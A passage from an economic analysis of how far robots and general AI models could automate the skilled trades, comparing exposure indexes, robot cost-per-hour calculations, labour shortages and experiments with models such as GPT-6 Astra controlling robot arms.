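| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Visualization | 5.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Oral expression | 1.54 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Raw exposure | | 5.27 | 2.86 |

Sartor and colleagues then standardised the raw scores, so that an average occupation scores 0 and an occupation one standard deviation above average scores 1. If the average raw score were 4 and the standard deviation 1, the building job would score +1.27 and the sales job −1.14.

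Among 22 job families, construction and extraction (mining and drilling) ranked as the most exposed to robots, at +1.12, and the least exposed to language models. Installation and repair, which includes general repairers and heating mechanics, ranked fifth for robots, at +0.92.

The average for a job family can hide large differences between its occupations. None of the five trades is among the 20 most exposed occupations. The construction jobs on that list are mostly machine operators, such as pile drivers and paving crews, and contractors already have excavators that dig without an operator. Airline pilots rank as high as 14th because spatial orientation relates to more of the robot capabilities than any other ability does, with an *R* of 11.75.

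The ranking depends very little on the details of robotics. Sartor and colleagues tested this by replacing all the capability ratings with a 1 for each of O*NET's 19 physical and movement abilities and a 0 for the rest. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. Saying that construction is the most robot-exposed family is therefore close to saying that construction is very physical work.

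The index's treatment of touch is a further weakness for judging the trades. The AI model rated the relation of sight to manual dexterity at only 0.38, and that of touch at 0.17. Removing touch sensing from the index moved the average occupation by 0.4 percentile points, the least of any capability. Yet Brooks thinks the lack of touch will stop humanoids from learning dexterity at all. These results are compatible with his view, because the index measures how many kinds of work a capability is relevant to, and a capability can be indispensable to the few kinds of work that need it.

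The averaging has a similar problem. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't represent a task that needs several capabilities at once. For example, a plumber fitting a pipe behind a wall has to grip it, feel the thread and decide where it should go, and a robot that could do only two of these things couldn't fit the pipe.

### Anthropic's ratings of today's robots

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) used an AI model to rate whether robots demonstrated so far could do each physical task in O*NET, and weighted the tasks by working time and employment. It defined a robot as any autonomous machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving cars.

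*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, reports that the ratings depend on the setting. Robots can do some tasks only in a place designed around them, such as an assembly line. They can do others in a reasonably orderly place, such as a warehouse, and a few in an unpredictable one, such as a public road.

Physical work takes up 46 per cent of US working hours. Anthropic found that robots could do 74 per cent of this work in at least one setting, which amounts to 34 per cent of all working hours. They could do most of it only in limited settings, and at a competitive cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Driving and warehouse jobs were highly exposed, and robots could do 97 per cent of packers' work. General repair was among the less exposed jobs, because today's robots can do little of it even in a highly controlled setting.

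The headline figure of 74 per cent is nearly useless for forecasting the trades. Physical work makes up 46 per cent of all working hours, and robots can't do 26 per cent of it, or 12 per cent of all working hours. The five main trades account for about 2.5 per cent of jobs, so the national figure could still be 74 per cent even if robots couldn't do any task in those trades.

For building work, a rating of "doable in a controlled setting" also gives some indication of how much carpentry could move off the building site. A packer's robot can work where the packer works, but if a robot can cut and join roof timbers only in a factory, the timbers have to be prefabricated there. The rating doesn't imply that a robot could work in somebody's attic.

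### Why the two robot indexes disagree about repair

| Index | What raises an occupation's score | Result for the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Resemblance to jobs that experts called automatable | Carpenters 72%, general repair 64%, plumbers 35%, electricians 15% |
| Webb | Tasks that resemble robot patents | Ranks occupations much as Sartor and colleagues do (correlation 0.79) |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that a language model could speed up | No exposed tasks for carpenters' and plumbers' helpers |
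| Sartor and colleagues | Abilities related to robot capabilities | Construction family +1.12, repair family +0.92 |
| Anthropic | Tasks that robots have shown they can do | General repair little exposed |

Replacing the cartridge in a leaking tap takes manual dexterity, a steady arm and the ability to spot what is wrong, all of which relate to many robot capabilities. Sartor and colleagues told their AI rater to assume that the robot already had each capability and to ignore whether current robots could match a person, so repair was bound to score well. Anthropic's rater had to consider whether any robot had done such a task, and for most repairs none had.

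Their scores agree reasonably well elsewhere, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.78 across 774 occupations. The largest disagreements Sartor and colleagues found show the same pattern as repair. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on the MIT and NYU index and near zero on Anthropic's. A dentist, like a plumber, works with small tools in a cramped space that is different every time and can't easily undo a bad cut.

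For forecasting, Anthropic's index describes the present better. The MIT and NYU index is closer to a list of work that robots could do if the engineering succeeded, and it gives no date for that. If an occupation scores high on the MIT and NYU index but low on Anthropic's, its automation depends heavily on progress in robotics. This seems to be true of general repair.

### How well the scores hold up

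Sartor and colleagues checked whether different raters agree by repeating the ratings with another AI model. The new occupation scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals, but individual ratings agreed less well, at 0.81. Most of the differences cancelled out in the averages, and O*NET's profiles largely determined the final order anyway.

They also asked seven people to rate how closely capability and ability were related in 50 of the 832 combinations. The people ranked the combinations in much the same order as the AI model did (a rank correlation of 0.81), but rated 82 per cent of them as more closely related. Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson (2026) also found, in other ratings of occupations, that AI judges order items much as people do but score them at the wrong level.

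Bias in the AI judge matters more for Anthropic's index than for Sartor's. Sartor's standardised score only ranks occupations, so it wouldn't change if the judge were too strict with all of them by the same amount. Anthropic's 74 per cent is an absolute level. If the judge were slightly too willing to accept that a demonstration covers a task, many borderline tasks would count as doable, and the total could rise by tens of points while packers still ranked above repairers. The finding that general repair is less exposed than warehouse work is therefore more trustworthy than the 74 per cent figure.

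As with Schaal's index, agreement between indexes is weaker evidence than it looks. Webb's and Anthropic's indexes have a correlation of 0.70, but both use O*NET's descriptions and separate physical from mental work.

Comparing exposure scores with real results is a harder test, which researchers can run for language models. An index by Edward Felten and colleagues ranked legal work second among job families for exposure to AI. When Mertens and colleagues had workers judge the models' output, legal work came tenth, because legal tasks had the lowest acceptance rate. Researchers can't test robot indexes this way for the trades, because too few robots do trade work.

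### What is left after 90 per cent

Even an accurate exposure index would measure only tasks, which is not enough to forecast employment. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the Toronto economist Joshua Gans asks when that would be true and when there would instead be fewer workers.

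If automation cut the labour needed for a given amount of work by 90 per cent, customers would have to order ten times as much work to keep employment steady. Demand alone is unlikely to grow that much. Cheaper doors might persuade some householders to replace doors they would otherwise have kept, but few would buy ten times as many. If the trades kept most of their jobs after robots could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the main reason would have to be that the labour needed had fallen by less than 90 per cent.

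There are good reasons to expect a smaller fall. Suppose a plumber spends 130 minutes on a repair:

| Part of the visit | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Travelling | 40 |
| Finding the fault | 20 |
| Taking apart, replacing and reassembling | 50 |
| Testing and talking to the customer | 20 |
| Total | 130 |

A robot that did all the dismantling and refitting would do most of the operations an observer could list. At best it would save 50 minutes, or 38 per cent of the visit. If the plumber had to wait beside it in case it got stuck, it would save no time. 최 describes a similar case from Anthropic's report. Robots with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result.

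The remaining work can also become more valuable. Gans and Avi Goldfarb build on Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, one bad step spoils the value of all the others. When a machine takes over some steps, people have more time to do the rest well. A plumber who no longer has to cut and carry pipe might test every joint more carefully, and fewer leaks would make the whole job worth more to the customer. Gans calls this the focus mechanism. If it is strong enough, automation can raise demand for the remaining workers.

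Which tasks are automated first affects wages as well as jobs. Autor and Neil Thompson, whom Gans cites, distinguish between automating the expert parts of a job and automating the rest. If robots drilled the holes and pulled the cable, an electrician's remaining work would be mostly diagnosis and design. Fewer people could do the job, so wages could rise while employment fell. If software found the faults and the electrician only fitted the parts, more people could do the job, so wages could fall while employment rose.

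The software case looks more likely to come first in the trades, since machines' ability to diagnose faults is improving faster than their ability to reach into walls. That suggests watching pay as well as the number of jobs. Licensing would slow the effect for electricians, because an untrained person with a good diagnostic app still couldn't legally do much of the work. General repairers usually don't have the protection of licensing.

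Average exposure also does not show how the automatable work is distributed. If robots could do half of the work of both carpenters and electricians, the two trades would have the same score on an exposure index. But suppose robots could do every carpentry task in new houses and none in old ones, while they could do half of the electrical tasks in every house. Builders of new houses could then do without carpenters, but every house would still need an electrician.

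Employers may also divide tasks among jobs differently. A contractor with several wiring robots might have one licensed electrician diagnose faults and approve work on five sites while less-trained workers move the machines and clear up after them. Official statistics might then show fewer electricians and more labourers, even if the number of people working on the wiring had not changed. Gans warns that a study that assumes fixed occupations can miss much of what happens to workers when jobs change this way.

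Adoption can come in jumps too, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating another. A contractor who has paid for a digital building model to guide a floor-marking robot can use the same model for a drilling robot. Use could therefore stay low for several years and then rise rapidly, and forecasters could not tell from a steady rise in an exposure index when that was about to happen.

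### Fifty years of exposed jobs

Anthropic's main evidence that exposure matters is that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. Webb had used patents to find the same pattern from 1980 to 2010. If the remaining tasks always grew to fill workers' time and customers always ordered enough extra work, exposed jobs should not have fallen behind.

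But the comparison can't show that robots caused the declines. Driving is among the most exposed work today, yet for nearly all of those 50 years no robot could carry a paying passenger, so any fall in drivers' relative pay during that time must have had other causes. Factory workers also faced foreign competition and older kinds of machinery over the same period. Direct studies of industrial robots have reached opposing conclusions about employment, as Anthropic noted in its earlier report on language models.

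The history also has limited relevance to repair, because it covers jobs in which machines took over repetitive work in places that employers could control. General repairers have had little such work to lose, and their numbers grew by about a fifth after 2012. It is reasonable to expect the same pressure on wages and jobs if robots learn to do repairs, but that has not happened in any repair trade in the past 50 years.

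Anthropic also estimated that, each year, robots became able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate, half of the work that is out of reach today would still be out of reach in 34 years. However, the average is based mostly on decades of scripted machines and includes only a few years of robots that learn from examples.

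## What a robot would have to cost

A robot that can do a task will take over paid work only if it also costs less than the person who does the task now. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that the same is true of AI in general, and that firms don't hand over work just because a demonstration succeeds. The comparison also depends on speed, because a slow robot may take an hour to do what a carpenter does in 20 minutes.

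### A break-even formula

The figure to compare with a worker's hourly cost is:

cost per worker-hour replaced = (*P* ÷ *H* + *m* + *s* × *W*) ÷ *v*

- *P* is the price of buying the robot and setting it up.
- *H* is the number of hours it works in its lifetime.
- *m* is upkeep per hour, including power, repairs and software.
- *s* is the share of each robot-hour that a supervisor spends on it, and *W* is what the supervisor costs per hour.
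- *v* is the robot's speed relative to a worker's.

A hypothetical robot that costs $100,000 and works for 10,000 hours costs $10 an hour. Upkeep adds $5 an hour, and a quarter of the time of a supervisor who costs $50 an hour adds $12.50, for a total of $27.50. If the robot works at a third of human speed, it needs three hours to do what a person does in one, so replacing an hour of human work costs $82.50.

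The median US carpenter earns about $29 an hour. If benefits and payroll taxes add 40 per cent, the employer pays about $41, half what the robot costs. Even if the maker gave the robot away, using it would still cost $52.50 per worker-hour replaced.

| Change to the example | Cost per worker-hour replaced |
|---|---|
| None | $82.50 |
| The robot costs half as much | $67.50 |
| The robot is free | $52.50 |
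| The robot needs no supervisor | $45.00 |
| The robot works twice as fast | $41.25 |
| The robot works as fast as a person | $27.50 |

Speed matters most here because every cost is divided by it, while a lower price reduces only one of those costs. One-third of human speed is at the favourable end of the range Epoch AI found. At a tenth of human speed, the same robot would cost $275 per worker-hour replaced.

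Reliability enters the formula through supervision. If a robot gets stuck once an hour and someone takes 15 minutes to fix the problem, *s* is a quarter. In the example, replacing one hour of a carpenter's time takes three robot-hours and therefore 45 minutes of a supervisor's time.

### What a warehouse humanoid costs

In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) reports that published estimates of a robot's cost range from $2 an hour to more than $35. The lowest figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software and maintenance but not the cost of buying or leasing the machine.

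The best public figures come from a securities filing by Agility Robotics, whose humanoid, Digit, moves plastic boxes in warehouses and factories. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that a customer pays about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Spread over five years, that comes to $107,000 a year. The hourly cost depends on how much the robot works:

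- On one 40-hour shift a week, it is about $51.
- On two 10-hour shifts, six days a week, it is about $17.

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, so the robot has to work about 68 hours a week to break even. This calculation leaves out supervision and assumes that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person. JPMorgan estimates that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids. If that applied to Digit, matching an hour of a worker's output would cost $34 even on the longest schedule, so the robot would never break even.

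Minevich gives a lower figure from the same filing, about $400,000 over five years, for Agility's next robot. That is $40 an hour on a single shift, and the robot would break even at around 2,700 hours a year, or 52 hours a week. A building site that works a normal 40-hour week would miss both targets, and those targets are for a robot that moves boxes, which is much easier than any of the trades.

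Agility had net sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million in 2025. Development probably accounts for much of the loss, but when a company loses this much, its lease price doesn't show what the robot costs to supply.

### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic's study of what robots can do also estimated what they would cost. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article about the study, explains that the study added up the costs of purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision. The study then compared the annual cost with that of people doing the same amount of work, and held wages and the content of jobs fixed.

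If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3 per cent a year, Anthropic expects the share of job tasks for which robots are cost-competitive to take 40 years to rise from 0.3 to 10 per cent.

Welding is the example closest to the trades. 최 reports that automating the whole job, not just the weld, would cost about five times as much as human labour. The extra machinery does the carrying, climbing and inspecting that a welder does between welds for the same wage.

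Making robots 20 per cent cheaper would raise the cost-competitive share only from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, so few tasks are close to break-even. Anthropic's model Claude estimated the costs, and if its figures were about a quarter too high throughout, the true share today would be 0.8 per cent. That would be a large proportional error, but robots would still be too expensive for nearly all work.

The 40-year figure is much less certain. If robots get 3 per cent cheaper each year, they will be 70 per cent cheaper after 40 years. The next table shows how long the same fall would take at other rates, and how long welding would take to reach parity if its whole cost fell at each rate.

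| Annual fall in cost | Years until robots are 70% cheaper | Years until automated welding matches human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |

The 40-year figure therefore depends mostly on the 3 per cent figure. 中村 notes that Anthropic itself allows that mass production and better capabilities could narrow the gap sooner.

### Will prices keep falling by 3 per cent a year?

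The past rate comes from a period when most robots were industrial arms, which engineers installed one factory at a time. Humanoids are at an earlier stage. Figures from the research firm Omdia, cited on the site Live in the Future, imply that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, fewer than the number of cars many factories build in a month. The Shanghai company AGIBOT shipped 5,100 of them, or 39 per cent.

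Tesla has begun early production on a line in California designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year. Palihapitiya (2026) points out in *Physical AI* that, at full speed, the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies sales of about 8,000 at most. Omdia's higher total probably includes smaller models. But Tesla has not yet produced robots at that rate, and it still has to find buyers with enough work for a million of them.

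Manufacturing costs per unit often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If that percentage were 15 for humanoid robots, and makers went from 20,000 robots in total to a million, cumulative output would double between five and six times and the cost per robot would fall by 60 per cent. Over ten years, that would be a fall of nearly 9 per cent a year, three times the past rate.

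Current prices don't give a clear starting point. The newsletter CedarOwl (2026), in *Will the cost of an AI Robot be higher than the salary*, puts humanoids at $5,900 to $250,000. If the price of a $90,000 industrial robot fell by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 90 years to reach $5,900. But a $5,900 humanoid is a different product from an industrial arm, and its price is a poor guide to the cost of a robot strong and precise enough to fit pipe.

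On the Digit figures, a humanoid approaches cost parity with a person only if it works long shifts at full human speed. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, describes humanoids as approaching parity across much of the global economy, and compares human workers to the horses that cars replaced within 15 years. The essay *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?* argues more plausibly that intelligence is now the main barrier, because cheap robots aren't yet reliable enough. Unreliability also makes a robot more expensive to use, since somebody has to watch it and redo its work. In the illustrative example, making the robot 70 per cent cheaper reduces the cost per worker-hour only from $82.50 to $61.50.

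General software could make a larger difference, because it affects several terms in the formula. Suppose that programming an industrial robot for a new part and building the clamps costs $5,000. That expense adds 50 cents an hour over 10,000 hours of identical work, but $500 an hour on a 10-hour job. If a tradesperson could instead teach the robot with an hour of demonstrations, setup would cost about $50, or $5 an hour on the short job. Better software should also make the robot faster and reduce the need for supervision. This is the best argument against projecting the old rate forward, since a trend in the price of robot arms doesn't include these savings.

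Investors disagree about whether one general machine is the best approach. Palihapitiya contrasts Elon Musk's bet on Optimus with Travis Kalanick's, whose company Atoms raised $1.7 billion in 2026. Kalanick thinks that humanoids suit small-scale tasks in places built for people, but that industrial work needs specialised machines. Both arguments fit the formula, because a specialised machine is usually faster at its one task, but a general one can work more hours. A ceiling-drilling robot may be idle once the holes are finished, while a general robot could then carry pipe and sweep the floor.

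### Integration, insurance and liability

Even if the hardware were cheap and the software good, a business would still have to pay to fit the robot into its work. Minevich calls a robot that needs an engineer every time its surroundings change "an ongoing integration project", and in repair work the surroundings change with every customer. Even a robot that needs no programming has to get into the house, find space to work and have somebody shut off the water.

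The formula also leaves out the cost of damage. Suppose a robot's pipe joints cause one more leak inside closed walls per 2,000 joints than a plumber's, and each leak does $10,000 of damage. The extra leaks add an average of $5 to the cost of each joint. If a plumber makes four joints an hour, the robot has to be $20 cheaper per worker-hour to cover them.

A contractor would normally insure against damage from faulty work, but insurers set premiums from records of past claims, and none exist for robot plumbers. Early premiums would probably include a margin for the uncertainty. After a leak, the contractor, the robot's maker and the developer of its software could each blame the others. Contractors already worry about this with robots that only mark floors. Where the law requires a licensed electrician to approve the work, some supervision cost would remain however good the robot became.

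One answer is for the robot company to sell finished work instead of machines, which Minevich calls "Labor-as-a-Service". A contractor might pay for each joint that passed a pressure test. The robot company would bear the cost of slow work, failures and idle time, and would have to charge enough to cover it. Unlike a small contractor, though, it could spread the risk over thousands of jobs and improve the robot, which it would have a strong reason to do.

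### Small firms and short jobs

A $100,000 robot would cost a self-employed carpenter with median earnings 20 months' pay. The main problem is that a small firm has too little work of any one kind to keep a robot busy, and renting one instead of buying it would not change that.

The plumber's visit from the discussion of exposure took 130 minutes, including 50 spent dismantling and refitting. A plumber who spent a 40-hour week on such visits would have about 15 hours of that work for the robot, or 800 hours a year. On Digit's lease terms, each of those hours would cost $134, before allowing for supervision or slow work. If the robot worked at half human speed, the visit would last three hours, and the plumber would have to wait for the robot or come back to collect it.

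The table compares two illustrative jobs for the same $100,000 robot over five years. In both, the robot works at half a human's speed, upkeep costs $5 an hour, and supervisors cost $50 an hour.

| | Hotel with hundreds of similar rooms | Repairs in private homes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use a year | 3,000 | 800 |
| Purchase, per robot-hour | $6.67 | $25 |
| Upkeep, per robot-hour | $5 | $5 |
| Supervision, per robot-hour | $5 (one person for ten robots) | $50 (a plumber stays with it) |
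| Cost per worker-hour replaced | $33 | $160 |
| The same, if the robot were free | $20 | $110 |

On these assumptions, the robot would be cheaper than a person in the hotel but nearly four times as expensive in homes. Supervision accounts for most of the cost difference between the two jobs, and the purchase price for less than a third.

This calculation would change if the robot was already in the house. Suppose a family had bought a humanoid to do the laundry, and it could also replace a leaking tap. Nobody would have to travel, and the housework would already have justified the purchase. The plumber's 130-minute visit would cost $217 at $100 an hour. Finding the fault and replacing the part takes a plumber 70 minutes, so a robot working at a tenth of that speed would need nearly 12 hours, which would cost $58 at $5 an hour. The family might not mind the wait if the rest of the house still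 had water, but they would need to trust the robot not to flood the kitchen, and to know who would pay if it did.

### Wages and labour shortages

A shortage of tradespeople should make robots more attractive. Lake (2026), in *America's 'silent army' of skilled tradespeople are retiring*, reports figures from the property company JLL. US employers posted nearly 600,000 jobs in major skilled trades in 2025, while about 150,000 people entered the trades through apprenticeships. More than one in five construction workers is over 55. JLL also cites an estimate that 2.1 million skilled-trade jobs could go unfilled by 2030.

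These figures exaggerate the shortage. An employer can fill a post by hiring from another firm, so not every posting needs a new entrant, and many people learn a trade without a registered apprenticeship. The 2.1 million figure equals about half of all jobs in the five main trades, so it must cover a much wider group of occupations if it is right at all. Rising pay would be better evidence of a shortage. Chris Power, whose company Hadrian automates defence manufacturing, predicts "massive hyperinflation in blue-collar salaries" and can't hire enough welders even though he uses welding robots.

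Higher wages in the trades would make robots more competitive, but supervisors' wages would probably rise too, offsetting part of the gain. Suppose pay doubled, so that a carpenter cost $82 an hour and a supervisor $100. The original robot, with one supervisor for every four robots, would then cost $120 per worker-hour replaced. It would still cost $38 more than the carpenter, compared with $41.50 more before the raise. If one person could supervise 20 robots, the robot would cost $52.50 to the carpenter's $41 before the raise, and $60 to the carpenter's $82 after it. A labor shortage therefore speeds up automation mainly when robots can already work with little help, or when a less-trained worker can look after them.

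A contractor who can't hire anyone at the going rate would compare the cost of a robot with the cost of delay instead of a worker's wage. If one missing electrician is holding up a project that loses $5,000 a day, a robot that can do the work is a bargain at $120 an hour. Such cases could give robot makers their first customers in the trades before robots are competitive at ordinary wages.

Robots are harder to justify where wages are low. Live in the Future, citing Roland Berger, notes that China has shipped 30 times as many humanoids as the United States, although Chinese manufacturing labour costs only $4 to $6 an hour. A robot that works at a third of human speed and needs $5 of upkeep an hour costs $15 in upkeep alone to do what a worker does in an hour. China may therefore have less reason than richer countries to use robots in its own trades.

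### Which trades would cross the line first

Robots probably already cost less than workers for painting large plain walls in some places. At the Singapore firm that uses painting robots, one worker with three robots does the work of six, so each robot replaces two painters. Counting $10 an hour for purchase, $5 for upkeep and a third of a $50 supervisor, each robot costs about $32 an hour, or $16 per worker-hour replaced. Even if purchase and upkeep cost several times more, the robot would still be cheaper than a worker who costs $41 an hour. Drywall finishing has similar advantages.

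Among the five main trades, carpentry tasks such as putting up wall frames and fixing boards in large new buildings look like the next candidates for automation. The work repeats from room to room, one supervisor can watch several machines, and an inspector can see most mistakes before anyone covers them. In *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*, McKinsey likewise expects humanoids to be most commercially feasible in repetitive projects, such as high-rises and large groups of similar houses. It also expects people to keep overseeing them for the foreseeable future, which makes the number of robots per supervisor especially important.

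Electrical work and pipefitting on large sites would probably be automated later, partly because mistakes can be far more expensive. Lake notes that a single electrical error in a data centre can cost millions in downtime. Data centres do contain long runs of similar cable and pipe, which favours automation. Electricians and pipefitters also earn slightly more than carpenters, but pay across the three trades differs by only about 5 per cent, which is trivial beside the possible differences in speed and supervision.

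Installing heating and cooling equipment in new buildings resembles pipefitting, but repairing it belongs with other repair work near the end of the order. General maintenance would probably come last, because it combines the widest range of tasks with the lowest labour cost, about $33 an hour on the same assumptions. The most likely exception is a hospital or hotel that already owns a cleaning robot and could use it for simple repairs without paying for travel or a second machine.

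## What more capable AI would change

Progress in general AI could bring forward the automation of the trades even if nobody set out to build robots for them. General-purpose models could control robots directly, speed up the engineering and manufacture of robots, or coach less skilled people through work that now takes an experienced tradesperson. Researchers have measured direct control in the most detail, and most of the results date from the second half of 2026.

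### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly assigned four to work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and four without it. Each team first steered its robot by hand. The team then had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and laser scanner, write a control program, and finally make the robot find and return the ball by itself.

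The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the hardware. The other team believed incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither robot fetched the ball autonomously, though the Claude team's robot could find it and push it around.

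That was in August 2025. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. The model finished four tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 and 361 minutes for the two human teams. It still failed to fetch the ball, because it could position the robot behind the ball but could not control the pushes. People using a hand controller had managed to control them after some practice.

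The model was therefore fastest at connecting to and programming the robot, which resembles office work. This still matters for the trades, because setting up a robot this way for each new job is a large share of its cost on short jobs. But pushing a ball involves much simpler physical contact than fitting a pipe.

### Different ways to connect a model to a robot

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that a model's success depends heavily on how it controls the robot. They had models from several companies use a simulated arm to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose every movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of tasks.

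General models succeeded far more often when a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposed each movement and they accepted or changed it. But every pairing did worse than the VLA alone, because the general model sometimes overruled good proposals. Pairing was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone. With the strongest general models, the pair completed some of them.

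Berman and colleagues also let the models move a small cross over the camera image and read off which object was under it and how far away it was. With this tool, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. Much of its trouble had therefore been in judging where things were.

The same weakness appeared on a real robot dog. No model could steer it once around an office corridor. One model identified a trash can, classed it as out of the way, and steered the robot into it. The models were also far too slow to control balance, which would need about 83 decisions a second. They made one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models ran.

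### GPT-6 Astra against specialised models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each task. Astra chose every target position, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of attempts, ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.3 per cent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 per cent with the same controls.

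| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Varied objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra's lead comes from tasks that depend on understanding an unfamiliar request. For example, it solved equations by arranging objects in 40 per cent of attempts, and no specialised model ever did. But it never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because it received written task descriptions and the specialised models did not.

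The results on open-ended tasks may matter more for repair work. Epoch AI identified transfer as the main obstacle for robots, and repairers meet new objects every day. A general model that can infer how an unfamiliar tap works could reduce the need to collect examples of every tap, but the robot would still need the physical skill to remove the cartridge.

Later studies raised Astra's RoboDojo score by giving it more help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) combined Astra with π0.5, an older VLA from Physical Intelligence, and had Astra study recorded demonstrations and write itself notes, reference movements and code. The range for Astra alone in the next table also includes a result from *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

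| Set-up on RoboDojo | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra alone | 15.6 to 26.9%, depending on the study |
| Astra reviewing π0.5's movements before the robot makes them | 25.8% |
| Astra reviewing π0.5's movements, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% |
| Astra with notes and up to ten times the usual number of steps | 81.9% |

Demonstrations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration with the objects arranged differently, its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent, perhaps because it copied positions that no longer applied. The notes drew on a whole training set, but they helped less on tasks that differed from it. This is a serious limit for repairs, because nobody records a demonstration of a fault before it occurs.

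The 81.9 per cent also depends on retries, which cost nothing in a simulator but can't undo a bad cut on a real job.

### Astra on real robots

Tests on physical robots give a better idea of how far Astra is from doing trade work. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had it attempt 16 household tasks three times each, without demonstrations, using two robot arms with two-fingered grippers. The table combines some of their results with others from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which covers eight kinds of robot.

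| Task | Successes | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Lining up a charger with a socket, without inserting it | 3 of 3 | Yu and colleagues |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Pulling the cap off a marker | 0 of 3 | Yu and colleagues |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | Yu and colleagues |
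| Unscrewing a nut while the other arm holds the bolt | 0 of 3 | Yu and colleagues |

Yu and colleagues grouped their tasks by the kind of contact involved. Astra succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts when it only had to grasp and align objects, and in 48 per cent when it also had to control force. It failed all 12 attempts at tasks that required letting go and gripping again while maintaining pressure, as in unscrewing a cap. Twelve attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 22 per cent, but nearly every plumbing repair includes a step of this kind.

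The hardware explains some of the failures. The arms had no force sensors, so Astra had to judge contact from images and joint positions. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use touch readings to correct its movements, although it succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts on their real robot. Specialised models can already do better at particular contact tasks, as Dyna Robotics showed with bottle caps.

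Dividing the work between a general model and a specialised one therefore looks more promising than using either alone. The general model could, for example, decide which joint to undo, and the specialised model could undo it. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot team reports reaching 48 per cent on part of RoboDojo by combining Astra with π0.5. *VICTR* (2026), which describes another robot-control method, calls Astra a capable planner but finds that robot-specific models are still better at physical execution.

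Astra is also slow and expensive to run. On one suite of simulated tasks that it nearly solves, an attempt took almost an hour and used about a million tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes), which cost roughly $1. A $100,000 robot and its upkeep would add $15 an hour, bringing the total to about $16. A carpenter who costs $41 an hour would cost 68 cents if they could do the task in a minute. Faster processing alone wouldn't make Astra cheaper than the carpenter, because the tokens already cost more than the carpenter's labour.

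These figures could soon be out of date. GPT-5.5 could do almost none of RoboDojo, but its successor ranked first on it. A forecaster who measured general models in the summer of 2026 and assumed steady improvement would have been badly wrong by the autumn, though right about plugs and screw caps.

### Faster research and more robots

AI could also help engineers build better robots. In an early example, Opus 4.7 wrote working software for the robot dog many times faster than people did. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, models also designed and ran the training of new controllers for legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the best controllers, taking four hours each, but no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

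Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, take this idea much further in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They assume that AI has already automated mental work, including research, and describe three stages of growth:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
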